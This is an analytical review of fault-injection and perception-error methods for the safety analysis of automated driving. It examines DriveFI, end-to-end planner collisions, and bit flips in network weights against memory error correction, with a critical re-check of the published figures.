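A fitted error model describes how often the perception system fails but not why, although an FMEA worksheet normally has a column for causes. *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, June 2026) starts from the causes, using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that assigns each effect a probability given its causes. The researchers, from Volvo Cars, the Dutch research institute TNO and the software company Zenseact, derived the network's structure from technical specifications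 and an FMEA of a car's camera. An FMEA can therefore help build a simulation as well as draw on its results.

The network follows an image from the road to the detector along three routes:

- Fog, drops on the lens and darkness reduce the contrast between a car and its background. Detection is likely to fail when the contrast is less than 3 times the noise, and usually succeeds above 6 times.
- Rain and hot air blur the edges, so a car looks larger or smaller than it is and seems nearer or farther away.
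- When two cars overlap in the image, the software that removes duplicate detections may delete one of them and leave a single, wrongly sized car.

At each step of the simulation, the model reads the weather and the true objects, calculates the probability of each error, and alters the object list. A driver-assistance function then uses the altered list to control the car's speed.

In the first scenario, the car approached a stationary car in the dark. The detector briefly lost the stationary car several times, but the approaching car slowed almost exactly as it did with perfect sensing. In the second, the car followed a moving car through fog and rain. Its speed again hardly changed, although its acceleration fluctuated. In the third, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed another vehicle. The model merged the two into one wide object that seemed closer than either, and the car braked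 sharply and unnecessarily. A fault list with only missed objects would have included the two mild errors but not the one that caused the braking.

These are example runs, not failure rates. The probabilities come from physical reasoning and rules of thumb, and Fei and colleagues have yet to calibrate them against real sensor data. The approach of Piazzoni and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because its error rates are measured but not linked to causes. DriveFI, a fault injector that can corrupt the outputs of driving modules, also uses a Bayesian network, but to predict which faults are dangerous.

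Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how errors pass from one stage of perception to the next. They injected camera faults into CARLA, connected to the Autoware driving software, and recorded the time of every bad image and every missed object. They describe the rate of misses at time *t* as

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ M × ω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

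where λ₀ is the rate without any camera fault and the sum runs over all bad images so far, at times tᵢ. Each bad image causes M extra misses on average, and ω sets how quickly its influence fades. In one numerical test, M was 1 and ω was 2, which means that 86% of the extra misses come within one unit of time after the bad image.

The researchers first estimated λ₀ from runs without faults. They then estimated M and ω from runs with faults, using an algorithm that calculates the probability that each earlier bad image caused a given miss. They fitted the formula to nine units of time and predicted the number of misses in the tenth, repeating this thirty times. The average error was smaller than that of a model that assumes a constant rate of misses, by 15.3% for images distorted by raindrops, 53.5% for noisy images and 34.2% for damaged ones.

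The constant-rate model is a weak baseline because it ignores the bad images. The formula is more useful for linking image faults to injected perception errors. Engineers could measure M once for a wet lens, using rendered images, and then reproduce the extra misses in many low-compute runs without images. Pan and colleagues counted misses but did not examine whether any led to a collision. Their test also covers only the step from the camera to the detector, not the later distance estimate.

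### Collisions with a vehicle the car had detected

All of these models assume that the danger comes from errors in the object list. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, two end-to-end driving models. Each is a single trained system that turns camera images into a planned path. Both ran in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that recreates recorded streets in realistic images and puts another vehicle in the car's way. The runs had no injected faults, so in FMEA terms they were golden runs.

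They counted the other vehicle as detected if the model's own detections included it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 m away. These are the results for DiffusionDrive, as shares of all runs in each scenario:

| Other vehicle | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Missed, collision | Missed, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
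| From the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions (27.8 out of 29.0), and SparseDrive in 95.8%. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in planning. They retrained only the planning part of each model, on 50 generated scenes of dangerous encounters mixed with normal driving. The collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive. This is good evidence that the models could have avoided many of the collisions with the perception they already had.

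Perception errors may still have contributed to some of the 96% of collisions in which the model detected the vehicle. A vehicle counts as detected even if the model missed it for almost half of the approach, and the experiments with Apollo suggest that one long gap can be enough to cause a crash. Long gaps probably explain only a minority of the collisions, because with a stricter threshold of 70%, the share with a detected vehicle is still 89.3% for DiffusionDrive and 92.5% for SparseDrive. The threshold also does not account for errors in position and speed, which made Apollo hit pedestrians it had detected. Some of the crashes that Seyam and colleagues attribute to planning may have begun with such errors.

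The 96% also depends on how rare misses were, and it does not measure how dangerous a miss is. In the oncoming scenarios, DiffusionDrive crashed in 79% of the few runs where it missed the other vehicle and in 56% of the runs where it detected the vehicle. An engineer could therefore still give "oncoming vehicle missed" a high severity score. But a worksheet in which nearly every row is a missed object would cover only about 4% of these collisions.

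The missing rows would describe failures between the object list and the car's controls, such as when the car detects a vehicle cutting in but keeps its speed. Apollo, which has separate perception and planning software, also had such failures. In the 2020 experiments, it could not safely handle a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, even when the simulator gave it the pedestrian's exact position. Engineers can find these cases without injecting anything, provided they keep the golden runs that end badly. Tian and colleagues' tool discards those runs, which is sensible for isolating the effect of a sensor fault, but doing so with DiffusionDrive would remove half of the side scenarios.

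Golden runs that end in a collision also distort the measured effect of an injected fault. If engineers deleted the other vehicle from DiffusionDrive's detections in the side scenarios, they might find a crash rate of 60%. The car already crashes in 50% of the runs without the fault, so only 10 percentage points would be due to the fault.

Deleting a vehicle from an end-to-end model's perception is harder than in Apollo, because the model's planner uses internal features instead of a list of objects. To search for dangerous scenes without rendering images, Seyam and colleagues trained a small adapter that converts the true object list into these features. A perception error model could alter the list before it reaches the adapter. On recorded scenes, however, using the adapter reproduced only 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's, so a campaign run this way could miss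 nearly half of the failures.

The two models may not be typical. Each test scene had one dangerous vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists in danger, and pedestrians may be harder to detect. But in scenes like these, a monitor that raises an alarm only when detections disappear would have given no warning before most of the collisions, so it should get a poor detection score.

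## DriveFI: predicting which faults are worth simulating

A fault that lasts one camera frame can occur in any frame of a drive, so a few minutes of driving contain thousands of possible start times for each kind of fault. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents DriveFI, a tool designed to avoid simulating them all. It estimates the effect of every fault with a quick calculation and simulates only the faults that look dangerous.

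Researchers at the University of Illinois and the chip maker NVIDIA tested DriveFI on two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. The study is seven years old, so its failure rates describe the software of that time. Later researchers still use its measure of danger and its argument against random injection.

### Safety potential

DriveFI needs a number that shows how close the car is to an accident at any moment. Jha and colleagues call it the safety potential:

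δ = safe distance − stopping distance.

The safe distance is the farthest the car can travel without hitting anything, and the stopping distance is how far it travels before it halts when braking as hard as is comfortable. The car is safe while δ, the safe distance minus the stopping distance, is above zero. The invented car travels at 20 m/s, needs 33.3 m to stop and has an obstacle 40 m ahead, so δ is 40 − 33.3 = 6.7 m. After four missed frames the obstacle is only 32 m away, so δ is −1.3 m and the car will hit it unless it can brake harder or swerve.

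Jha and colleagues also calculate δ sideways and treat the edges of the lane as obstacles, so leaving the lane counts as unsafe. On a curve the stopping distance has no simple formula, and they compute it step by step from the equations of motion:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v tan φ) / L,

where x and y are the car's position, v its speed, θ its heading, φ its steering angle and L the distance between its axles. They assume that the car holds its steering angle and brakes at a constant rate. On a straight road this gives the familiar v²/(2 × braking rate). The model leaves out skidding, slopes and the weather.

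It also leaves out the time the software needs to react. *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019), the group's previous tool, added the distance the car covers while it recognizes a hazard and sends the brake command. For the invented car, one frame of delay reduces its 6.7 m of safety potential by 2 m, or nearly a third.

A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. The first condition excludes cases where the car was heading for a crash anyway, as DiffusionDrive was in half of its side scenarios. Jha and colleagues give a motorway example at 33.5 m/s. Another car cuts in and reduces δ from 20 m to 2 m, which is still safe. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, δ falls below zero, and the car can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision.

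### Why most faults disappear

The researchers injected faults at random before they built a way to select them. Some of these were transient processor faults, the flipped bits that cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can cause. A flipped bit may have no effect, make the program crash or hang, or produce a wrong number without any sign of an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

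Jha and colleagues ran DriveAV 2,400 times on three motorway scenarios. In each run they corrupted the result of one randomly chosen instruction on the graphics processor (GPU), which runs most of the neural-network computation. The software crashed or hung in 7.35% of the runs. In 1.9%, about 46 runs, the fault changed a steering, throttle or brake command. None of these runs became dangerous, but with only 46 of them, the true hazard rate among such faults could still be about 6%.

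Several layers of the driving system mask errors:

- New sensor data arrive 7.5 times a second in these simulations, so the software soon replaces a wrong result with a fresh one.
- Sensor fusion can outvote an error in the data from one camera or lidar.
- The tracker remembers an object that vanishes from a single frame.
- A PID controller, like the one on the e-bike, smooths sudden jumps in the commands.
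- The car corrects itself. When the researchers corrupted the throttle in 30 consecutive scenes, DriveAV sped up and then braked more than in the golden run until it had undone the change.

The last kind of masking works only when the car has enough time and space. In another run with 30 corrupted scenes, the fault came too late for the car to slow down, and the car ended in an unsafe state. The tracker and the fresh inputs also don't always mask a fault immediately. In a few cases, a processor fault made DriveAV misclassify an object for up to eight consecutive frames, about a second.

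Jha and colleagues report that 0.02% of the processor faults led to a misclassified object. That would be about half a run out of 2,400, so the percentage presumably counts something smaller, such as individual detections. This makes it weak support for their conclusion that perception resists faults better than the other modules.

But other studies found the same ranking. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, flipped bits in the Autoware driving software and measured how often an error in one program changed the final output. The rates were 20%, 71% and 80% for three small programs near the end of the chain, which follow the path and check the commands. Errors in the perception programs changed the output far less often. *FaultGene* reports that flips in control programs reduced mission success most and flips in perception least, especially in sharp turns and while overtaking. Hsiao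 and colleagues had found much the same in their simulated drones.

This helps fill in the FMEA column that lists countermeasures. Wan and colleagues duplicated the hardware only for planning and control, and used a simple check for implausible values everywhere else. With this protection, none of the bit flips they injected changed Autoware's output, and the computer used 4% more energy. Running everything on three computers also stopped all the errors but used 170% more energy.

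The ranking holds only for brief processor errors, because fresh inputs cannot end the long detection gaps that Kaul and colleagues found.

The 7.35% of runs in which the system crashed or hung also need a row in the worksheet. Jha and colleagues reasonably expect a backup system to take over, but these runs did not test one. After its lidar stopped sending data, Matos and colleagues' van kept driving until it hit something, which is a reason to simulate the takeover too.

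It is uncertain how well the injected flips match real processor faults. Jha and colleagues flipped one or two bits at a time. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU and found that single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip events. They injected permanent faults, in which a gate sticks at one value, so the proportions may differ for transient faults. Still, a campaign that flips only single bits probably misses many of the wrong values a GPU can produce.

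### Corrupting the software's own variables

To study errors that survive the first layers of masking, Jha and colleagues changed the software modules' outputs directly. Each of their 41 fault types sets one output to one wrong value. Throttle, brake and steering go to their minimum or maximum. Speeds and positions only double or halve, because the software might recognize a bigger error as a fault. An object's class changes, for example from pedestrian to vehicle, or the object disappears.

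When a fault of this kind lasted for a single, randomly chosen scene (one camera frame), it caused no hazards in either driving system. A run counted as a hazard if the car came within 1 m of the nearest object in its path or strayed more than 0.8 m from the centre of its lane.

Faults that lasted for 10 to 100 consecutive scenes did more harm. In 46% of the Apollo runs with a corrupted steering angle, the car came closer to an object or strayed farther from the centre of the lane than in any golden run. The same happened in 43% of runs with a corrupted lane type, 10% with a corrupted obstacle class and 7% with a corrupted throttle. DriveAV coped much better with missing lanes and obstacles. It has an additional network that looks for free road, so it can avoid an obstacle that the object detector has lost. Because the two systems respond differently to the same faults, an engineer could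 not copy these worksheet rows from one car to the other.

### Predicting the effect of a fault

Jha and colleagues considered faults that last one scene more realistic than longer ones, and wanted to find the rare moments when such a fault is enough to cause an accident. Combining 41 fault types with 2,400 scenes gives 98,400 possible faults, which would take 615 days to simulate at 9 minutes each.

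DriveFI instead predicts δ with a Bayesian network, the kind of cause-and-effect diagram that Fei and colleagues later used for camera errors. Its nodes are variables such as the perceived objects, the planner's requested throttle, the smoothed throttle, and the car's speed and heading. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, so the requested throttle points to the smoothed throttle, which points to the speed a moment later. The network repeats this diagram for three successive moments.

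Each variable follows a normal distribution around a weighted sum of the variables that point to it. The researchers fitted the weights to recordings of simulated drives. They included drives with random faults because some variables hardly change in normal driving, so the network could not learn their influence from normal drives alone.

DriveFI treats a fault as an intervention. For a full-throttle fault, it sets the throttle to full and removes the arrows that lead into it, so that the network cannot infer anything about the road from the throttle. Cars in normal driving accelerate hard mostly when the road is empty, so a network that only observed full throttle would infer that the road was probably empty and predict no danger. DriveFI keeps the arrows that lead out of the throttle, so the predicted speed still rises. Everything the throttle does not influence keeps its value from the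 golden run.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The simulator does a golden run and stores all the variables for every scene.
2. For each scene and each fault type, the network predicts the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one moment later. DriveFI calculates the new stopping distance and δ. If δ was positive and is now zero or negative, the fault goes on the list of critical faults.
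3. The simulator runs the faults on that list, one per run, to check whether they really cause a hazard.

The second step is fast because it needs no simulator. But its predictions can flag harmless faults and miss dangerous ones. A weighted sum cannot represent a threshold well, such as an emergency brake that engages only below a certain distance. The network also predicts only one moment ahead, so it may miss an error that takes two seconds to cause trouble.

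The invented car shows why so few faults end up on the list. If a fault makes it accelerate at 3 m/s² for one scene, which lasts 0.13 seconds, its speed rises from 20 to 20.4 m/s and δ shrinks by about 1.4 m. If the car should have been braking at 6 m/s² in that scene, δ shrinks by about 4 m. The car has 6.7 m to spare, so it would avoid a collision in both cases. A one-scene fault can cause a collision only when the car already has little room, and it reduces δ most when the car should be braking.

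### The selected faults

Jha and colleagues used the network on Apollo in three city scenarios, and it selected 561 faults in less than 4 hours. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) caused hazards, which occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. About 95% of the hazards were collisions with a pedestrian, and the rest were lane departures. In one of the scenes, the median closest distance to an object was 11.19 m in the fault-free runs and 0.32 m with the selected faults.

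The dangerous moments fit the arithmetic above. When Apollo first registered a pedestrian, the critical fault was to delete or misclassify the pedestrian. The tracker cannot bridge that gap because it has no earlier detections of the pedestrian. When the car began to brake, the critical fault was to accelerate. On turns with no vehicle ahead to follow, losing the lane markings or corrupting the steering was enough to create danger.

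The location of the fault also mattered. Among the 561 faults, the outputs that appeared most often were the throttle (24%), the input to the PID controller (18%) and the obstacle class after sensor fusion (15%). The network never selected the obstacle class from the camera alone, presumably because the lidar can still correct it. A worksheet should therefore have separate rows for "wrong obstacle class" before and after fusion.

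If each scene lasts 0.13 seconds, the 68 scenes add up to about nine seconds of driving, so many of them are probably neighbouring frames of the same encounter. For an FMEA, the useful result is a handful of dangerous moments and the faults that matter in each.

### Is it really 3,690 times faster?

The predictions took 4 hours, and the simulations that confirmed which of the 561 faults were real hazards took about 54 hours more. With 58 hours in total, the speed-up over the 615 days is about 250-fold. Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speed-up, which compares the 615 days with only the 4 hours of prediction.

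The 615 days also need correcting, but upward. A note under the results table gives 98,400 as the number of faults per scenario, and the reported percentages of critical faults give a total of 561 only if that is right. The three scenarios together then have 295,200 possible faults. The 54 hours also work out to 5.8 minutes per run instead of 9.

| Basis of the comparison | Simulating every fault | DriveFI | Speed-up |
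|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 615 days | 4 hours | 3,690 |
| With the confirming runs | 615 days | 58 hours | about 250 |
| All three scenarios, 9 minutes per run | 1,845 days | 58 hours | about 760 |
| All three scenarios, 5.8 minutes per run | 1,184 days | 58 hours | about 490 |

These totals exclude the training data, which came from drives with random faults. The whole random campaign took several weeks. That effort is worthwhile if the same network serves many campaigns, but Baidu was releasing new versions of Apollo every week at the time, and a changed module may need a newly fitted network.

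Simulating every fault is also an unrealistic baseline, because engineers can simulate a random sample instead. If 460 of the 295,200 faults (0.16%) are hazards, the chance that *n* random draws all miss them is (1 − 0.0016)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 1,900 draws. At 9 minutes each, those draws would take 12 days. Finding most of the hazards would take far longer.

Jha and colleagues report that about 5,000 random injections over several weeks found no hazard, which is puzzling. If the injections had been drawn uniformly from the list, they should have found about eight hazards, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 2,500. But many were not drawn from the list. The 2,400 processor faults ran on DriveAV, in motorway scenarios where nobody tried the Bayesian selection. Other runs gave a randomly chosen output any value in its range, which is usually milder than the extreme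 values on the list.

Some of the random runs did use the 41 fault types, and it is harder to explain why these found no hazards. The researchers say that they injected each fault into 20 to 50 randomly chosen scenes for the training data. If they did this at least 20 times for each type in each Apollo scenario, they made at least 2,460 draws from the list. That many draws should have produced about four hazards, and the chance of none is about 2%. They may have made fewer such runs with Apollo, or the random runs may have differed from the selected ones in some other way. So the comparison shows that random injection is wasteful, but it is poor evidence of how wasteful.

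A simple rule would have been a tougher comparison. Rubaiyat and colleagues had already timed faults by conditions such as "too close and still closing". If such a rule could pick out the 68 dangerous scenes, trying all 41 fault types in each would take 2,788 runs, or about 11 days, and would find the same 460 hazards. The network's choice of fault types cuts this to 561 runs, a factor of five. The rest of the reduction, a factor of about 100, comes from choosing the scenes, and a rule might do some of that just as well.

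### Faults nobody checked

Of the faults the network selected, 82% were dangerous. The share of all dangerous faults that it selected is unknown, because Jha and colleagues did not simulate a sample of the roughly 294,600 faults it rejected. DriveFI is therefore good evidence for including certain faults in the worksheet with a high severity score, but it is no evidence for giving the others a low one.

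Simulating 3,000 rejected faults to check for hazards would take 12 days. Even if none was a hazard, the true share of hazards among the rejected faults could still be 0.1%. That would be almost 300 missed hazards, compared with 460 found.

DriveFI chose faults that looked dangerous, so the 82%, like the violation counts of Tian and colleagues, is not a probability of harm given a fault. For a fault of random type at a random moment in these scenarios, the estimate is the 0.16% given above, plus any dangerous faults the network missed. That 0.16% is about 500 times lower than 82%. It also assumes that all 41 fault types are equally likely, but a processor fault would rarely produce exactly a maximum throttle command.

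### What the scenarios allowed

| Apollo scenario | Scenes with a critical fault | Share of the 98,400 faults selected |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles only in another lane | 0 of 2,400 | 0% |
| Pedestrian | 21 of 2,400 | 0.20% |
| Pedestrian and turns | 47 of 2,400 | 0.36% |

In the scenario without critical faults, the car had nobody ahead or behind in its lane. A single wrong command was not enough to push it into the next lane, and there was nothing else to hit. An engineer who had only this scenario would list all 41 faults as harmless. The average over the three scenarios is no more meaningful, because adding ten scenarios with empty roads would lower it without making the car safer.

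None of the study's six scenarios had a vehicle following the car, so needless full braking could not cause a rear-end collision. Braking also usually raises δ, because it shortens the stopping distance. This may partly explain why 23 of the 41 fault types never appeared among the selected faults. A worksheet row for "brake stuck at maximum" would need a scenario with a car close behind and a safety measure that includes that car.

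### What later work took from it

The safety potential, δ, also proved useful without fault injection. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a study from the same group, instead varied how the vehicles around Apollo drove. A search program kept the variations in which δ fell lowest at any point in the drive, then combined and altered them to make new ones. In 20 hours it found 13 crashes that Apollo should have avoided, compared with 5 for an existing method based on reinforcement learning and 1 for random variation.

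In one of the crashes, Apollo mistook two cars side by side for a single car in the next lane and kept accelerating. An analyst could have filled in that row of the FMEA without injecting a fault. Li and colleagues point out that DriveFI looks for vulnerability to hardware faults, not design flaws like this one.

Jha and colleagues had suggested collecting the dangerous scenes in a library for other tests. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, also treats this kind of fault injection as a way to find critical scenarios as well as critical faults. Jha, Cui and colleagues later proposed DiverseAV, a detector for silent data corruption in driving computers, in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*.

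Other researchers pursue the same goal with different models. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes an earlier tool, DELFASE, that searches for critical faults with generative neural networks. The paper's own method uses large language models to generate fault tests for cars. Such models don't need a hand-drawn diagram of the software, but without one engineers can't follow the arrows to see why the tool predicts that a fault will be dangerous.

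Of DriveFI's contributions, its argument against random sampling has held up best. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites DriveFI for this argument and activates faults when simple driving rules indicate danger. The faults it injects are in the network's weights, and they persist even as new sensor data arrives. DriveFI left out such faults because Jha and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the computer's memory.

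## Bit errors in the weights of a driver-assistance network

DriveFI injected bit flips into the processor, and results from new sensor data soon replaced most of the wrong ones. A bit flip in a stored weight lasts longer, because the car's computer normally loads the weights into memory once, when the software starts, and reuses them for every frame.

By 2018, the group behind DriveFI had built a tool that could inject such faults. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tool adds noise to a network's weights while the network drives a car in the CARLA simulator. The first results cover corrupted inputs and delays between the network's decision and the car's action, but not weight noise.

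### What a flipped bit does to a weight

A 32-bit weight consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

weight = ± 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

A weight of 0.75 changes as follows if one of these bits flips:

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.75000006 |
| First fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
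| Highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out the general limits on how much one flipped bit can change a weight. A flipped fraction bit changes the weight by at most half its size, and a flipped sign bit changes it by twice its size. Flipping exponent bit *p*, counted from 0 at the lowest, multiplies the weight by 2^(2^p) if the bit goes from 0 to 1 and divides it by the same factor if it goes from 1 to 0. For the highest exponent bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸.

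Of the 32 bits in each weight, the highest exponent bit causes the largest change when flipped. Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so this bit is 0 and flipping it makes the weight enormous. The exponent bits just below it are mostly 1, and flipping one of those shrinks the weight almost to zero. That removes one connection out of millions, and the network usually still works.

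Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, compared the effects of flipping different bits in closed-loop simulation. They used Learning by Cheating, a research network that drives a simulated car without a human driver, and corrupted its 500 most influential weights one at a time. Single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, and single flips in the fraction caused the fewest.

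Schmedding and colleagues also flipped two random bits in a random weight, 1,000 times. The car crashed in 5.9% of these runs. Two random bits out of 32 include the highest exponent bit 6.25% of the time, so this bit may account for most of the crashes, but they do not break the random runs down by bit.

The effect of bit errors also depends on the type of network. In tests by Ko and colleagues, two language models lost accuracy at bit error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than a conventional image network did. The language models use transformers, an architecture that lets one wrong value influence many others. Results from older driving networks may therefore underestimate the effect of bit errors on newer ones that include transformers.

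### Choosing the bits and the moment

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a search method called STAFI and tried it on openpilot, the driver-assistance software that Rubaiyat and colleagues had tested with false radar distances. Openpilot's network, Supercombo, predicts the lane lines, the vehicle ahead and the path the car should take.

In every simulated scenario, the car travels at 35 mph and starts 50 m behind another vehicle. In the four scenarios, both vehicles follow a curve, the vehicle ahead slows to 20 mph at an intersection, the vehicle ahead stops for an obstacle, or a third vehicle cuts in. Zhao and colleagues defined five fault types by the behaviour they wanted to provoke: accelerating, steering left, steering right, and accelerating while steering to either side. They ran each fault type 20 times in each scenario, for a total of 400 runs of up to a minute each.

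The search for bits to flip runs before the simulation. It ranks the weights by their influence on the predicted path, uses recorded drives to test flips in the highest-ranked weights, and keeps the two flips that push the path furthest in the intended direction. The selected flips were mostly in exponent and sign bits.

Driving rules like those of Rubaiyat and colleagues determine when the software switches to the damaged network. For an acceleration fault, it switches when the car is already close to the vehicle ahead and still getting closer. In the comparison runs, it switched at a random time between 20 and 40 seconds.

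| Flipped bits | Moment | Too close to the vehicle ahead | Lane departure | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Chosen | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random, within the 20 most influential weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Found by the search | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Found by the search | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

Which bits were flipped mattered far more than when they were flipped. Choosing the bits raised the share of runs with a following-distance hazard from 0.5% to 31%, and choosing the moment as well added only 11 percentage points. With random bits, choosing the moment made no difference. A flipped bit stays in the weight, so a flip made at a harmless moment is still present at a dangerous one. DriveFI's faults last only one frame, and most of the saving in testing there came from picking the right moments.

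The experiment probably understates how much timing matters, because Zhao and colleagues chose the window from 20 to 40 seconds as a period when the car was fast and the gap was shrinking. A random moment from the whole run would have been less dangerous. Choosing the moment also cut the average time before a hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds, which leaves a driver less time to react. Faults that steered the car to the right caused hazards soonest. All 80 of those runs included a lane departure, and the first hazard came after 1.3 seconds on average, less than the driver reaction time of 1.8 seconds that Rubaiyat and colleagues used.

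The comparison with random bits is also weaker than it looks, because all of its runs flipped only sign bits, while the search could choose exponent bits. Schmedding and colleagues had flipped any two bits in one of openpilot's 50 most influential weights, and 22.7% of their runs had a hazard. When Zhao and colleagues flipped sign bits in the top 50, almost no runs had one. The scenarios differ, but flipping only sign bits probably made the comparison too easy for the search to beat.

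This affects the main claim that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best comparison method. That number is the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates (42.25% + 76%) divided by the same sum for the comparison method (3% + 1%). The 1% is the rate of lane departures without any fault.

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the test on openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 in this format multiplies a weight by 65,536, far less than in the 32-bit format. They used only the acceleration fault and two scenarios, which gave 40 runs per condition. Flipping the bits found by the search led to a following-distance hazard in 35% of runs, a lane departure in 50% and a collision with the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. Random sign flips in the 50 most influential weights caused one lane departure and nothing else. The redesigned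 network is therefore still vulnerable, but 40 runs are too few to tell whether it is any safer than the older one.

### The worst case and the rate

A collision in 85.5% of runs is strong evidence for a high severity score, since it shows that two wrong bits can make the car crash. It is almost no evidence about occurrence, because the search looked for the worst flips. Zhao and colleagues put the number of possible double-bit flips at more than 53 billion. They cite Schmedding and colleagues, whose own table gives 5.8 billion for Supercombo and counts each pair of bits twice. If the search yields one pair of bits per fault type, all 400 runs tested only five pairs.

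The random campaign by Schmedding and colleagues better shows the effect of an average flip. They injected 1,000 random double flips into Supercombo, each within one weight, on a curved road in cloudy weather. Hazards occurred in 2.6% of the runs, and one run ended in an accident. In 21.4% of the runs, openpilot detected a problem, usually that the planner could not compute a feasible path, and handed control to the driver.

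The checks helped less when the flips were in the 50 most influential weights. The share of runs with a hazard rose to 22.7%, and the share of handovers fell to 18.3%. An engineer who based the detection score on random flips would therefore overestimate how well the checks detect the dangerous ones.

To set the occurrence score, engineers need to know how often memory fails in use. The corrigendum to *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports 72 and 96 faults per billion hours of operation for server memory chips from two manufacturers. About 23% of the faults affected more than one bit.

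Many computers protect their memory with an error-correcting code, which stores extra check bits with the data. The common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, so it can correct any single flipped bit in that group and detect any two. According to Beigi and colleagues, this version leaves 17 and 23 uncorrectable faults per billion chip-hours. A stronger code called chipkill can reconstruct the output of a whole failed chip, and it leaves no uncorrectable faults when the fault is confined to a single chip.

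In a year, a hypothetical fleet of a million cars, each with 16 memory chips and 400 hours on the road, would accumulate 6.4 billion chip-hours. At these rates, the fleet would have 460 to 620 memory faults in that year, and the common code could not correct 110 to 150 of them. Supercombo's weights take up 23 MB, less than 0.1% of a 32 GB memory. If they took up the full 0.1%, an uncorrectable fault would hit the weights in one of the fleet's cars every seven to nine years.

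The last factor is the chance that such a fault causes a hazard. With the 2.6% from the random flips, the fleet would have one hazard in roughly 300 years. An engineer who used the 85.5% from the search would predict a collision every 8 to 11 years.

The estimate is very rough. A network that filled 10% of the memory would be hit 100 times as often, and cars get hotter than server rooms. Neither campaign simulated a fault that affects a whole row of memory, which can corrupt many weights at once. Occurrence scores should count faults rather than errors, because one broken cell can produce a new error every time the computer reads it. Ko and colleagues cite a study of 100,000 servers with 0.07 memory errors per chip per month, or about 96,000 per billion hours. That is around 1,000 times the fault rates of Beigi and colleagues, presumably in large part because of these repeated errors.

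### What error correction changes

Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because the common error-correcting code cannot correct them, but it does detect them. A car that reloaded its weights or handed over control when the code detected an error would not keep driving on a damaged network. The simulated collisions therefore apply to a computer that has no error correction or does not act on detected errors. The search as they describe it may also pick two bits in different weights. If those weights belong to different 64-bit groups, each group has only one flip, and the code corrects both.

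Only errors of three or more bits can go undetected. Buch, an engineer at the memory maker Micron, explains why in *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety* (2023). Eight check bits can form 256 patterns. One pattern means "no error", and 72 others each point to one flipped bit. A badly corrupted group of bits produces one of these 73 patterns by chance in 73/256, or 28.5%, of cases. The memory then passes on the wrong data as correct, or tries to repair the error by flipping a correct bit. The code detects the other 71.5%.

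Buch attributes about 30% of the fault rate of a recent low-power memory chip, the type used in cars, to multi-bit and addressing errors, and concludes that the common error-correcting code cannot meet the hardware targets of ISO 26262. Engineers have two low-overhead alternatives. They can use the code's 8 check bits only for detection, which catches 99.6% of multi-bit errors but corrects none, or add 16 check bits to every 256 bits of data, which catches the same share and also corrects single-bit flips.

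This suggests that a campaign on protected memory should inject three or more bit flips, because those errors could reach the network undetected. In the tests with Learning by Cheating, triple flips caused more hazards than double flips.

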